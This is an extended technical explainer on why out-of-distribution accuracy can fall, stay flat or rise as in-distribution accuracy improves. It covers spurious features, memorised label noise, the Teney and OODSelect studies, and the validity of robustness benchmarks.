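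With an exponential loss, v levels off at ½·ln(0.9/0.1), or about 1.1, while u keeps growing in proportion to the logarithm of the training time t. Cutting the ratio v/u from 0.1 to 0.05 therefore takes nearly 60,000 times as long as it took to reach 0.1. Nagarajan and colleagues prove in general that this ratio shrinks only like 1/ln t, and that it shrinks more slowly when the spurious correlation is stronger.

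In this idealised example, u stays larger than v, so the classifier remains correct even when every background is reversed. It fails only if the background signal also becomes stronger. At a ratio of 0.1, for instance, it would have to be more than ten times as strong as in training.

To test the statistical skew separately, the researchers made two copies of a set of images, with a spurious cue that matched the label in one copy and contradicted it in the other. They repeated the matching copy until it outnumbered the other by ten to one. Repeating images doesn't change the hardest example in each group, so it creates no geometric skew. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks trained on the unbalanced set were more vulnerable to changes in the cue than networks trained on a balanced set.

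Some of their other experiments show that a spurious feature can be hard to recognise by eye. They tinted most of a set of cat and dog photographs blue and the rest green, with no correlation between tint and species. When all the test images were green, a ResNet's accuracy fell by at least 20%. They trace this drop to a less visible correlation between the label and the difference between two colour channels, which a developer would miss by checking only whether tint predicted species.

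*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) extends this kind of proof beyond linear classifiers. In an XOR task, the label depends on whether two inputs agree, so no linear classifier can learn it. The paper points out that many methods for avoiding spurious features assume, with little theoretical support, that networks learn those features faster, or that they learn both kinds of feature and only weight them badly in the last layer.

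These results explain why training relies on spurious features, but they don't by themselves explain why OOD accuracy would fall as ID accuracy rises. If shape fully determines the label, a classifier that uses shape correctly has perfect accuracy on both datasets, so using the background cannot improve it. The trade-off returns when a network has learned shape imperfectly from a limited number of images. Using the background can then correct some of its mistakes on held-out ID images, just as x₂ made up for the noise in x₁.

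### Memorised labels and irrelevant features

Wrong labels in the training data can also produce a falling line. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) study models that fit every training label, including the wrong ones, in data with many nuisance features. These are features that have nothing to do with the label, such as the exact brightness of one corner of an image.

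Suppose someone has labelled a picture of a cow "camel". The features that identify cows cannot explain this label, so a model can fit it only by using whatever else is peculiar to that picture. It then puts weight on many nuisance features. On new ID images these features vary at random and their effects largely cancel out, so ID accuracy suffers little. If a shift moves many of them at once, their effects can add up and lower OOD accuracy.

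Sanyal's group prove this for a linear classifier when the shift leaves the useful features alone and changes only nuisance features. Let m be the number of nuisance features with nonzero weight. Their theorem for inputs with a positive score requires three conditions:

1. Each of the m weights has a size between τ and M, so none of them is negligible.
2. The average shift pushes against the classifier. On average, weighted by the size of the weights, it moves each nuisance feature by at least γ in the direction that lowers the score.
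3. No positive score is larger than τγm, so the classifier has no safety margin big enough to absorb the shift.

If C is the highest positive score and σ describes how much the shift varies in each feature, the shift reverses the classification of such an input with probability at least

1 − exp( −m(τγ − C/m)² / (2σ²M²) )

For example, if every nuisance weight has size 0.1, with γ = 0.25, σ = 1 and C = 2, each nuisance feature lowers the score by 0.025 on average. This is negligible for one feature, but several hundred together lower the score considerably.

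| Nuisance features in use (m) | Average drop in score | Guaranteed chance of reversal |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 12% |
| 200 | 5 | 89% |
| 400 | 10 | over 99.9% |

A shift in one direction harms only one of the two classes, so Sanyal and colleagues extend the result to mixtures of shifts in opposite directions and to data in which only some inputs have small scores. They also prove that, for the smallest-weight linear model that fits the training data exactly, fitting noisy labels can produce the large nuisance weights that the first condition requires.

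The second condition is the hardest to accept. The paper argues that even a slight misalignment is enough, because an average shift exactly perpendicular to the weights would be very unlikely. But in its simulation, ID and OOD accuracy were inversely correlated only when the shift was within about 45° of the direction that hurts the classifier most, and the relation became more positive as the angle approached 90°. The simulation has 299 nuisance features, and a random direction in that many dimensions is nearly always within a few degrees of 90°. In the main version, the researchers chose the direction of the shift separately for each trained classifier, using the signs of its weights, so the result shows only that an inverse correlation can happen, as with the adversarial shifts in earlier sections.

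The experiments on images are better evidence, because their shift did not depend on the trained model. In one, three-layer networks of different widths learned to separate low from high digits in a version of ColoredMNIST. The researchers tied colour to the label for 35% of the images in one training domain and 70% in another, but for only 10% in the OOD test. They also corrupted some of the labels and trained every network until it fitted all the labels. ID and OOD accuracy rose together when there was little label noise, but the correlation became negative with more noise.

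The larger experiment used satellite images from FMoW. The task was to recognise five kinds of site, and 90% of the training images followed a fixed pairing between the kind of site and the region of the world. The OOD images came from a later period and did not follow this pairing. Sanyal and colleagues fine-tuned about 400 ImageNet-pretrained networks, varying the architecture, width, learning rate and regularisation strength. In the noisy version, they corrupted each training label with probability 0.5.

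| Training labels | Region tied to label? | Fitted every training label? | Relation between ID and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Yes | Yes | Positive |
| Noisy | Yes | Yes | Negative |
| Noisy | Yes | No | Positive, but weaker than with clean labels |
| Noisy | No | Yes | Almost none |

The networks that did not fit every label used early stopping, stronger regularisation or fewer units per layer. Their OOD accuracy still rose with ID accuracy, so neither noisy labels nor the spurious link between region and label was enough to reverse the relation alone. In this dataset, the reversal required both, along with enough training to memorise the label errors. Plausibly, the spurious correlation supplies the alignment in the second condition, because when the link to region disappears, many features change together in a direction that the networks have learned to rely on.

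An error rate of 0.5 is far higher than in most carefully labelled datasets. The digit experiment suggests that the effect grows gradually with noise, so at ordinary error rates it may weaken the rising trend rather than reverse it.

In the linear simulation, the researchers flipped 20% of the labels and trained classifiers on datasets of increasing size. As the datasets grew, ID accuracy rose because the classifiers learned the one useful feature better. OOD accuracy fell because larger datasets contain more wrong labels, about 60 in 300 examples and 600 in 3,000. With more data, the classifiers put larger weights on more nuisance features. Without label noise, both accuracies rose with dataset size. Stronger regularisation improved both accuracies in the noisy case, but at every strength larger datasets still gave lower OOD accuracy.

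This result comes from the simulation in which the shift was aimed at each classifier, so its size does not show how large the effect would be in practice. The effect is also limited for a model of fixed size, because with far more examples than adjustable weights, the model can no longer fit all the wrong labels and its weights on irrelevant features should shrink. Large networks may not reach that limit, since they can memorise very large datasets.

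In the two-feature regression, the objective is at fault, because even a perfect estimate of the ID optimum would put a weight of 0.8 on the spurious feature. With memorised noise, the nuisance feature has no value for predicting new ID data, and the problem is fitting a finite training set too closely. A developer who sees OOD accuracy fall as ID accuracy rises can check for memorised noise by correcting the training labels, or by comparing networks that stopped before they had fitted every label. If the trend persists with clean labels, a feature that truly helps on the ID data is the more likely cause.

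## Falling lines in real data, and why they were missed

Much of the evidence for falling lines so far comes from algebra, simulations and heavily corrupted labels. Teney and colleagues looked for them among ordinary models on datasets that OOD researchers already used. The dataset they studied in most detail was Camelyon17, on which Wenzel and colleagues had found a vertical line.

### Camelyon17, one network at a time

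The task in Camelyon17 is to decide whether a patch of lymph-node tissue contains a tumour. Teney and colleagues took ten copies of the image network DenseNet-121, each trained from a different seed, and retrained only the last layer, a linear classifier that turns the network's features into an answer. They used ten new seeds and ten training lengths, from one to ten epochs, for each network, which produced 1,000 ERM classifiers.

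Teney and colleagues drew a separate plot for each network. Within a plot, the new seeds made little difference, but longer training raised ID accuracy slightly and lowered OOD accuracy. This falling trend appeared for nearly all ten networks. It is easy to overlook because the classifiers' ID accuracies are so close together. They also published magnified plots, based on a second set of OOD images, that cover only two or three percentage points on each axis.

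To cover a wider range, they also used the similarity penalty mentioned earlier, training 24 classifiers at a time on the same frozen features. The full loss is

L = L_classification + λ · L_diversity

L_diversity = Σₓ Σ_{i<j} ∇gᵢ(h) · ∇gⱼ(h)

Here h is the network's list of features for training image x, gᵢ(h) is the highest class score that classifier i gives h, and ∇gᵢ(h) is the gradient of that score with respect to the features. As with the image collages, perpendicular gradients, whose dot product is zero, mean that two classifiers respond to different features. With 24 classifiers, the inner sum runs over 276 pairs.

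For a linear classifier, the gradient is the list of weights for the class it chose, so the penalty pushes the weights of different classifiers apart. Two classifiers that both have weights (1, 0) on two features add 1 to the penalty for each image, while classifiers with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) add nothing. The classification loss keeps the classifiers from spreading into directions that are useless for finding tumours. The researchers set λ to 10 because this gave a wide range of ID accuracies.

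These runs produced another 24,000 classifiers. On the plots, whose ID axes run from 70% to 100%, OOD accuracy first rises with ID accuracy and then falls, as in the two-feature regression. The ERM classifiers lie near the right-hand end, where the trend is already downward. The rise and fall are unclear for some networks, because even this many classifiers leave large parts of the plot empty.

Teney and colleagues then showed how easily the falling trend disappears. Of the 1,000 ERM classifiers, they kept only the 100 trained for ten epochs and put all ten networks in one plot. The points formed a vertical line, much like the one in the earlier study. Leaving out the shorter runs removed the classifiers whose OOD accuracy had not yet fallen. Merging the plots also hid the trend within each network, because the differences between networks are much larger. In the magnified plots, for example,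 OOD accuracy is around 80% for one network and around 88% for another.

The vertical line still correctly shows that ID accuracy does not help a developer choose among the ten networks, which is underspecification. The falling lines show that, once the developer has chosen a network, training its last layer for the highest ID accuracy lowers OOD accuracy somewhat, which is misspecification. On this dataset, the choice of network matters more, affecting OOD accuracy by about eight points, compared with about two for the training of the last layer.

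The researchers point out that methods that build in more knowledge about the task have exceeded both the highest ID accuracy and the highest OOD accuracy of the researchers' own models on Camelyon17, so the falling branch is not a limit of the task. A trade-off between the two accuracies can hold for every classifier on one set of features and disappear with better features.

### Five more datasets

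Teney and colleagues picked five more datasets from the OOD literature without knowing which patterns they would show. This time they used no diversity penalty. They trained standard networks with well-known methods, repeated each experiment with ten seeds and plotted every epoch.

| Dataset | Task | What differs OOD | OOD score |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildTime-arXiv | Assign the abstract of a preprint to one of 172 categories | Time period | Accuracy |
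| Waterbirds | Tell two kinds of bird apart | Which background goes with which bird | Worst-group accuracy |
| CivilComments | Recognise toxic internet comments | How topics and toxicity go together | Worst-group accuracy |
| WildTime-Yearbook | Classify yearbook portraits as male or female | Time period | Average accuracy and accuracy in the worst five-year period |
| WildTime-MIMIC-Readmission | Predict whether a patient will soon return to hospital | Time period | AUROC |

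Worst-group accuracy is a model's lowest accuracy on any predefined group, such as one kind of bird on one kind of background. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who returned than to a randomly chosen patient who did not, so random guessing gives 50%.

The trade-off was clear on WildTime-arXiv, where higher ID accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy both among the seeds and epochs of one training method and between methods. The researchers fine-tuned a very small version of BERT with ERM and several alternatives, such as sampling every category equally often, training on blends of two examples (mixup), and correcting the finished model's predictions for a changed mix of categories. Some of these methods mainly change how often a model predicts each category, so part of the trade-off may come from research topics becoming more or less popular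 over the years rather than from misleading clues in the text.

Waterbirds also gave falling patterns, both for fully fine-tuned networks and for linear classifiers on frozen features. Its artificial images pair each kind of bird mostly with one background in training and reverse the pairing in the test. It therefore demonstrates the mechanism well, but is weak evidence about how often falling lines occur in data not designed to produce them.

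On CivilComments, the pattern depended on the training method. When the researchers trained only a linear classifier on frozen features, the model with the best average accuracy was also nearly the best on the worst group. When they fine-tuned the whole network, average and worst-group accuracy usually peaked at different epochs and then declined, which made the trade-off larger. Both methods used the same data and pretrained network, so the pattern cannot come from the two datasets alone.

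On Yearbook, OOD accuracy mostly rose with ID accuracy, with a small trade-off among the models with the highest ID accuracy. The researchers note that this is the range in which the best models are compared. On MIMIC-Readmission, the relation was mostly positive throughout. Sampling the two classes equally often improved both the ID and OOD scores, and choosing the epoch by OOD score would have added little.

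The paper reports inverse patterns on four of the five datasets. Only two of the four are pronounced regardless of the training method, and one of those is artificial.

Teney and colleagues also found inverse patterns in earlier papers, some of which did not highlight them. Results by Gokhale and colleagues show a clear inverse pattern on three tests of whether one sentence implies another, but a positive pattern on question answering, where the shift was milder. In *Deconstructing Distributions* (2022), Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues built CIFAR-10-NEG, a set of images on which classifiers do worse the better they do on ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

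The two accuracies can also follow a curve, so a single line can be the wrong shape to look for. In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) compared accuracy on a dataset's majority and minority groups and found a curve they call a "moon shape". It appeared across architectures, training settings and training lengths, and bent more when the spurious correlation in the training data was stronger.

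The cow and camel example shows how such a curve can arise. The majority images show animals on their usual background, and the minority images show them on the wrong one. A network that has learned nothing scores 50% on both groups. If it learns to follow the background on 80% of images and guesses on the rest, it scores 90% on the majority and 10% on the minority. If it later follows the background on only 20% of images and classifies the rest by shape with 98% accuracy, it scores 98.4% and 78.4%. Minority accuracy falls and then rises, while majority accuracy rises throughout. Plotting only the first two networks would give a falling line, and plotting only the last two would give a rising one.

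### How common are falling lines?

The disagreement with Wenzel and colleagues is mainly about what their 172 plots without a falling line show. They had concluded that practitioners should focus on ID accuracy, and speculated that large pretrained models run little risk of overfitting to the data of a new task. Mania and Sra had suggested, along related lines, that rising lines are common because most benchmarks contain only mild shifts. Teney and colleagues reply that the choice of models could also explain the missing falling lines. The merged Camelyon17 plot shows that the choice of models can hide a falling line, but not that it did so in the other plots.

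Reviewers of an earlier version of the paper objected that the finding was unsurprising, because few people would deny that focusing on ID accuracy alone may not give the best OOD accuracy. In a published summary of the reviews, Teney and colleagues reply that they wish this were self-evident, but that several papers recommend exactly that focus. Reviewers also objected that the earlier studies had never claimed a rising line for every dataset. Teney and colleagues accept this as a description of the experiments, but say that later researchers assume the rising line and build it into their methods, where no result can contradict it.

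In one of their examples, Angarano and colleagues compared modern image networks with training methods designed for OOD data, and concluded that better networks help more. But Angarano and colleagues kept only the models with the highest ID accuracy, and trained all of them for a fixed, large number of epochs. A method that gives up some ID accuracy to gain OOD accuracy could not have done well in this comparison.

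Reviewers also asked why the paper relied so much on one dataset. The researchers added the other five and argued that their claim needs far less evidence than the claim that falling lines do not occur. A single real example is enough to show that a developer cannot assume the line will rise.

This argument is sound, but it doesn't show how often falling lines occur, which Teney and colleagues say is difficult to estimate. Even if their five datasets were a random sample of all tasks, a count of four out of five would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 28% to 99%. And they are not a random sample, since researchers put datasets into the OOD literature because models have trouble with them. Naganuma and colleagues varied the training settings more than earlier studies had and found a broader range of relations than the straight line. This supports the claim that the choice of models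 matters, but it doesn't give a rate for falling lines.

### Falling subsets inside a rising line

Averaging over different kinds of test images can also hide a falling trend. Suppose one model has 80% ID accuracy and another has 90%. The second model does worse than the first on 40% of the OOD images (55% accuracy against 60%) and better on the other 60% (75% against 60%). Over all the OOD images, the first model scores 60% and the second 67%, so the plot shows a rising line.

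Salaudeen and colleagues developed a method called OODSelect to find such subsets. It needs no information about the images apart from which models classify them correctly, and it works as follows:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of models on the same ID data, varying the architecture, pretraining and settings.
2. Record which models label each OOD example correctly.
3. Fix a number S of examples to select, and give each example j a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1.
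4. Adjust the weights by gradient descent to minimise r + λ(S − Σ sⱼ)². Here r is the correlation between the models' ID accuracy and their accuracy on the selected examples, both in probits, and the second term keeps the total weight close to S.
5. Compute r again on models that played no part in the selection.

Trying every subset would take far too long, and gradient descent may miss the best one. The researchers used 60% of the models for the selection, 20% to choose among selection runs, and the remaining 20% to calculate the final figures. For each dataset, they recommend using the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The table lists these subsets and their rank correlations ρ.

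| OOD data | Examples | r on all of them | Selected | r on selected | ρ on selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from one institution | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | +0.28 |
| VLCS, photographs from LabelMe | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
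| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Camera traps, one new site | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS, sketches | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | +0.35 |

The most striking case is the chest X-rays, where the task is to say whether an image shows any abnormality. With a slightly smaller subset of 50,000 images, r was −0.83. The chest X-rays are also the only dataset where the selected examples make up more than half of the total.

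The results are weaker for VLCS, PACS and hospital 5. The correlations for VLCS and PACS are within about two standard errors of zero. For PACS and hospital 5, r is negative but the rank correlation is positive, which suggests that a few models with extreme accuracies produce the negative r. According to the paper, using rank correlation instead of r does not change its conclusions, but it does change the sign for these two subsets.

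### Guarding against hard and mislabelled examples

Salaudeen and colleagues tested whether OODSelect only collects examples that are very hard or have wrong labels. They compared each subset with an equally large set of the examples that models misclassified most often, and with a random set. Random sets of the sizes in the table had correlations between 0.79 and 0.99. The hardest examples had a correlation of 0.84 on the chest X-rays and 0.98 on CivilComments, so difficulty does not explain the subsets there. On VLCS, however, the hardest 800 photographs had a correlation of −0.23, close to the −0.33 for the selected ones.

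Another comparison used the OOD images farthest from the ID images according to CLIP. ID and OOD accuracy were often positively correlated on these sets, and the negative correlations did not reappear. Models with higher ID accuracy therefore do not necessarily do worse on images that look unusual.

The researchers also checked whether the subsets depend on particular architectures. They selected examples using some families of networks and tested others on them, such as ResNets and vision transformers. The correlation on the chest X-rays weakened but stayed negative. For models like CLIP that classified the images without training on the dataset, accuracy on the ID images and on the selected ones rose together, with correlations from 0.62 to 1.00. The researchers warn against reading this as a sign of robustness, because such models may have seen neither kind of image before, or both.

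The evidence that the subsets are "semantically coherent", as the paper describes them, is mixed. Subsets of different sizes overlap much more than random ones would, which shows that the selection is stable but not that it corresponds to anything a doctor or biologist would recognise. In the camera-trap data, the selected images included partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while the images left out included centred bobcats in daylight. Among the chest X-rays, the category "Pleural Other", which covers certain conditions of the lining of the lungs, made up 68% of the selected images and 61% of the full set. The mix of patients by sex and race also differed. When the researchers used language and vision models to describe what set the selected images apart, the descriptions were inconsistent, and one for a subset of everyday photographs mentioned X-rays.

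### What a selected subset can prove

The method searches for a negative correlation, so finding one is less surprising than it would be in a group of images chosen beforehand. With two models, a negative correlation is almost guaranteed. Suppose they label 70% and 80% of the OOD images correctly, and both are right on 65%. Then only the weaker model is right on 5% of the images, and only the stronger one on 15%. If we drop that 15%, the weaker model scores 82% on the remaining 85% of the images and the stronger one scores 76%. A subset that reverses their ranking exists whenever the weaker model gets any image right that the stronger one gets wrong.

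Finding a subset with a negative correlation is much harder with thousands of models, because the same images have to reverse the order of most of them. Testing on held-out models also rules out subsets that only fit the chance errors of the models used for the selection. If models differed only in overall skill, and a more skilled model were more likely to be right on every image, no subset would give a negative correlation on new models. The chest X-ray and CivilComments results are therefore good evidence that models with higher ID accuracy tend to do worse on a large, fixed set of examples.

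They are weaker evidence that spurious features are the cause. Wrong labels can have the same effect in a task with two classes, because a model is marked wrong when it recognises the true class of a mislabelled image. A model that recognises the true class of 90% of such images scores 10% on them, and one that recognises 70% scores 30%, which gives a perfectly straight falling line. A subset needs only enough mislabelled images to outweigh the rising trend among its other images, so this explanation doesn't require three quarters of the chest X-rays to have wrong labels, which would be implausible. The selection has also already removed many of the images on which better models do best.

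A subset's accuracy could also fall because some models give one of the two answers more readily than others. Suppose 10 of 100 comments are toxic. A classifier that never labels a comment toxic is right on all 90 harmless comments and wrong on the other 10. A better classifier catches 8 of the toxic comments but also flags 3 harmless ones, so it is right on 95 comments overall but only 87 of the harmless ones. The more accurate classifier does worse on a subset that contains 90% of the data, although neither classifier uses a spurious feature. For the chest X-rays, Salaudeen and colleagues report that images without any abnormality make up 39% of the selected images and 38% of the full set, so the simplest form of this explanation fails there. The same comparison would help test the explanation for CivilComments.

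Running the selection on held-out ID images would help separate these explanations. Wrong labels and different thresholds should produce falling subsets in the ID data too. If large falling subsets appear only in the OOD data, a feature whose meaning changes between the two sources is a more likely cause.

Fixing the groups in advance avoids the selection problem. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) describes a text-classification test in which a cue involving actors goes with the label in training. At test time the cue is absent, agrees with the label or contradicts it. ERM scored 75.9%, 87.0% and 57.4% in these three conditions. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a training method that Arjovsky and colleagues proposed to favour robust features, scored 71.6%, 72.6% and 67.1%. ERM has the higher average across the three conditions, 73.4% to 70.4%, even though it depends far more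 on the cue. The comparison covers only two training methods, so it does not establish a trend across models, but it confirms that pooling can hide a failure even when no one has searched for examples that show the failure.

Even where the subsets reflect spurious features, people can disagree about what that implies. Under the definition Salaudeen and colleagues use, a correlation that helps on the OOD data as a whole is not spurious, and the paper mentions this as an alternative reading of its results. It responds that a benchmark collected from the real world can contain the same bias in its training and test data, so a model that relies on the bias appears to work while it fails particular groups. On a rising line, the model with the highest ID accuracy remains a good choice for a developer who wants the fewest errors overall, but it may be a poor choice for a hospital that mostly treats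 the kinds of patients in the falling subset.

Salaudeen and colleagues write in one published version of their abstract that the rising line is "often" an artefact of pooling, and in the conference version that it "can be". The weaker wording fits the evidence better, because a negative trend in 6% or 25% of the data does not make the rising trend in the rest an artefact.

### Can the usual benchmarks reveal a falling line?

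In a separate study with a different team, Salaudeen and colleagues asked whether popular OOD benchmarks contain the kind of shift that reveals a model's reliance on spurious features. They derived necessary and sufficient conditions for such a shift and proved that a strong rising line disappears when these conditions hold. An earlier paper by Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024), describes one such condition in words: the spurious correlation has to reverse in the OOD data, or its signal has to become sufficiently weak compared with the noise.

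The two-feature regression in the previous section shows why weakening the spurious feature slightly is not enough. The feature's noise variance had to rise from 0.25 to more than 1.5 before using it did more harm than good. If a benchmark raised the variance only fivefold, to 1.25, researchers trying to show the value of ignoring the feature would find that ERM, which uses it, still performs better.

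The field had been puzzled that ERM often achieves the highest OOD accuracy on benchmarks meant to show its weakness. Salaudeen and colleagues examined leading datasets and found that most have a rising line. According to Stanford HAI, the datasets came from two widely used collections, DomainBed and WILDS. The researchers recommend choosing benchmarks without a rising line, and warn that averaging a method's results over several datasets can hide the results on the few that matter. To build better benchmarks, they suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, because these can suddenly change which features occur together.

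A benchmark with a strong rising line fails the audit's conditions, because the line is absent whenever they hold. But the line's absence does not show that the conditions hold. It can also be absent because the labels are noisy, the models have nearly equal ID accuracies, or no model has learned anything that transfers. This matters for OODSelect, whose subsets are presented as test sets that satisfy the conditions. The selection guarantees that the rising line is gone, but not that a change in a spurious feature is the reason.

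Whether a benchmark shows a clear line also depends on which models are plotted. Miller and colleagues found no clear line on Camelyon17, with an R² of 0.40. The 944 models in the OODSelect study gave a correlation of 0.80 for hospital 5 (R² of 0.64) and 0.99 for hospital 4 (R² of 0.98). Those models range from old, small networks to modern ones, and a few very weak models can greatly raise the correlation. For hospital 5, the rank correlation was only 0.48. An auditor could therefore reject Camelyon17 as a test of spurious correlations with one set of models and accept it with another, although Teney's group found falling trends within single training runs.

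*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) evaluates benchmarks without relying on the slope of a line. Because results on different benchmarks often disagree, it examines eight benchmarks and 22 methods for reducing reliance on spurious features. On a useful benchmark, ERM should fail, the methods should get clearly different scores, and the results should agree with those of other benchmarks that measure the same thing. A benchmark on which every method does equally badly on the worst group would fail the second condition even if its plot showed a steeply falling line.

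## No transfer, and whether the size of the shift decides the pattern

When OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises, some models still do well OOD, although ID accuracy is a poor guide to which ones. In the no-transfer pattern, OOD accuracy is low at every level of ID accuracy, so the developer has no good model to choose.

### The low horizontal line

Teney and colleagues take their example from Wenzel and colleagues, who trained networks on DomainNet's infographics and tested them on its quick drawings. Infographics are colourful and full of text, while a quick drawing is a few black strokes, so much of what helps a network classify one is missing from the other.

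The result is unusual even for DomainNet. With 345 classes, random guessing is right 0.3% of the time. DeiT, the most accurate of the nine architectures, averaged 68% accuracy ID and 30% OOD over all pairs of styles, and that OOD accuracy is about a hundred times chance.

The failure may also be less complete than it looks in the plot. The main text of the study presents this pair as a horizontal line, but a caption in the appendix describes all the DomainNet pairs as showing clear relationships. Both descriptions could be right if OOD accuracy rises too little to see on an axis that runs up to 80%. Suppose the OOD probit is half the ID probit minus 2. Networks with ID accuracies of 20% and 60% then have OOD accuracies of 0.8% and 3.1%. Both points lie at the bottom of the plot, but the better network is right about four times as often. With 10,000 test images, the uncertainty is only about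 0.2 and 0.3 percentage points, too small to explain the difference. This would be weak positive transfer, although both networks would be too inaccurate OOD to be of much use.

### Ruling out look-alikes

The first step is to work out the chance level, which is 1/K for K equally common classes. That is 50% for Camelyon17, 14% for PACS (seven classes) and 1.5% for Office-Home (65 classes), so an accuracy of 14% is a complete failure on PACS but not on Office-Home. If the classes are unequal, a model can beat 1/K by always giving the most common answer. DeiT averaged 34% OOD on the ten-class camera-trap sites, but a model that always named the same animal would score about the same at a site where that animal appears in a third of the photographs. Averaging the per-class accuracies removes this advantage, because a constant answer then scores exactly 1/K.

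Low OOD accuracy can also mean that the models have learned little. On RxRx1, a set of microscope images of cells, DeiT's accuracy was 7.5% ID and 6.1% OOD. Wenzel and colleagues saw a clear relationship between the two accuracies there, so most of what the networks learned transferred.

Accuracy well below chance is a sign that a model relies on a feature whose relation to the label is reversed in the test data. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports that ERM scored 29.9% on a two-class version of Colored MNIST, even with settings chosen using data from the test distribution. Swapping every answer would give 70.1%, so the answers contain a lot of information about the label. The network had learned to rely on colour, which has the opposite relation to the label in the test data. IRM reached 60.2%, which shows that the images also contain a usable robust feature. This is misspecification,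 since a model that had found nothing useful would have scored about 50%.

A classifier can follow a consistent rule and still score exactly at chance. Ye and colleagues used CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, to build a test of recognising blond hair. In one of the training sets, 96% of the blond people are women and 96% of the others are men, while the test set contains equal numbers of all four combinations of hair colour and gender. A classifier that looked only at gender would score 96% on that training set and 50% on the test. It would be right about every blond woman and wrong about every blond man, which a developer would see by checking each group separately. The networks trained with ERM scored 87.2% on the test, so they had mostly learned to look at hair.

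The labels must also mean the same thing in both datasets. In *NICO++*, Zhang, He and colleagues give the example of a circle that belongs to class A in the training data and class B in the test data. No model can learn this change without information about the test data. A simpler mistake is to number the classes in a different order, which can make a perfect model look useless. To detect this, the developer can count the model's answers for each true class. If the model gives the same wrong answer for nearly all the images of one class, and does this in class after class, the numbering is probably wrong.

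The last check is to train on some labelled OOD data and test on the rest. Training only a new last layer, with the rest of the network fixed, shows whether the network's features carry any signal about the OOD labels. If that fails, the developer can train a whole network on the OOD data.

| New last layer | Whole network | Likely reason for the low line |
|---|---|---|
| Well above chance | Not needed | The features are useful, but the original last layer misuses them |
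| At chance | Well above chance | The network does not extract the features that matter OOD |
| At chance | At chance | The inputs lack the information, the labels are wrong or there are too few examples |

*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) expresses this comparison as relative regret, which is the OOD error of a model trained on ID data, divided by the lowest OOD error the same type of model can reach, minus 1. On NICO++, a benchmark of photographs of 80 kinds of object in different settings, Zhang and colleagues report 77.1% OOD accuracy for ERM and 89.0% for a model trained on data from the test settings. The errors are 22.9% and 11.0%, so the relative regret is about 1.1. If the regret is near zero and OOD accuracy is low, the OOD task is too hard, and better transfer would not help.

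When the line is horizontal but well above chance, the models share features that work on both datasets, so this is not an example of no transfer. They differ in ways that change ID accuracy but not OOD accuracy.

### Does a larger shift lead to the next pattern?

Teney and colleagues base their informal ordering on the idea that a larger shift makes more features spurious. They also cite adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model, as support. Researchers have found a trade-off between accuracy on ordinary inputs and on altered ones, and Teney and colleagues regard the altered inputs as an extreme shift. But the alterations are often too small for people to notice. They are extreme only if we measure a shift by how much it harms accuracy, and that makes the ordering partly true by definition.

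For mild shifts, we can prove that two models keep their order OOD if their ID accuracies are far enough apart. Let δ be the total variation distance between the ID and OOD distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. A model's accuracy is the probability that it labels an example correctly, so its ID and OOD accuracies differ by at most δ. If the ID accuracies of two models differ by more than 2δ, the model with the higher ID accuracy must therefore also have the higher OOD accuracy.

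This guarantee covers very few real cases. Ye and colleagues prove a bound implying that a network shown equal numbers of examples from both datasets can identify the source at most (1 + δ)/2 of the time. If a network succeeds 60% of the time, δ is at least 0.2, and only models whose accuracies differ by more than 40 points are sure to keep their order. A network can tell sketches from photographs almost every time, so δ is close to 1 and the guarantee applies to no pair of models.

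When shifts are severe, the order of the patterns can reverse, so that a larger shift turns no transfer into misspecification. In the cow and camel example, suppose shape is useless OOD, giving the right label on only 50% of images. If the background's reliability drops from 90% to 50%, every model scores 50% OOD and the line is flat, which is no transfer. If it drops further, to 10%, OOD accuracy falls from 50% to 10% as models rely more on the background, which is misspecification.

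Wenzel and colleagues compared the patterns with a practical measure of difficulty, the share of ID accuracy that models lose OOD. The table shows this measure for their average DeiT results.

| Task | Share of ID accuracy lost | Patterns in the plots |
|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 2% | Rising |
| Camelyon17 | 14% | Vertical |
| FMoW | 14% | Rising |
| RxRx1 | 19% | Rising |
| Car seats | 21% | Nearly all vertical |
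| VLCS | 24% | Rising or vertical |
| Office-Home | 24% | Rising |
| PACS | 31% | Rising or vertical |
| DomainNet | 57% | Nearly all rising |
| Camera-trap sites | 61% | Flat or cloud |

The tasks at the extremes of the table fit the ordering, but those between them do not. DomainNet loses four times as large a share of its accuracy as Camelyon17, yet its lines mostly rise. Across all their models, Wenzel and colleagues found that the correlation between ID and OOD error seemed largely independent of difficulty. These are averages over ten tasks, some of which contain many pairs, and lost accuracy is a rough measure of the distance between two distributions, but a strong effect of the shift's size should still have been visible.

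### Diversity shift and correlation shift

Teney and colleagues suggest refining their ordering with two measures from Ye and colleagues, one for new kinds of input and one for changed relations between features and labels. Both measures concern features that do not determine the label, such as the background. Let z be the value of these features, with density p in the ID data and q in the OOD data.

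diversity shift = ½ ∫ |p(z) − q(z)| dz, over values of z that occur in only one dataset

correlation shift = ½ ∫ √(p(z)q(z)) · Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz, over values of z that occur in both

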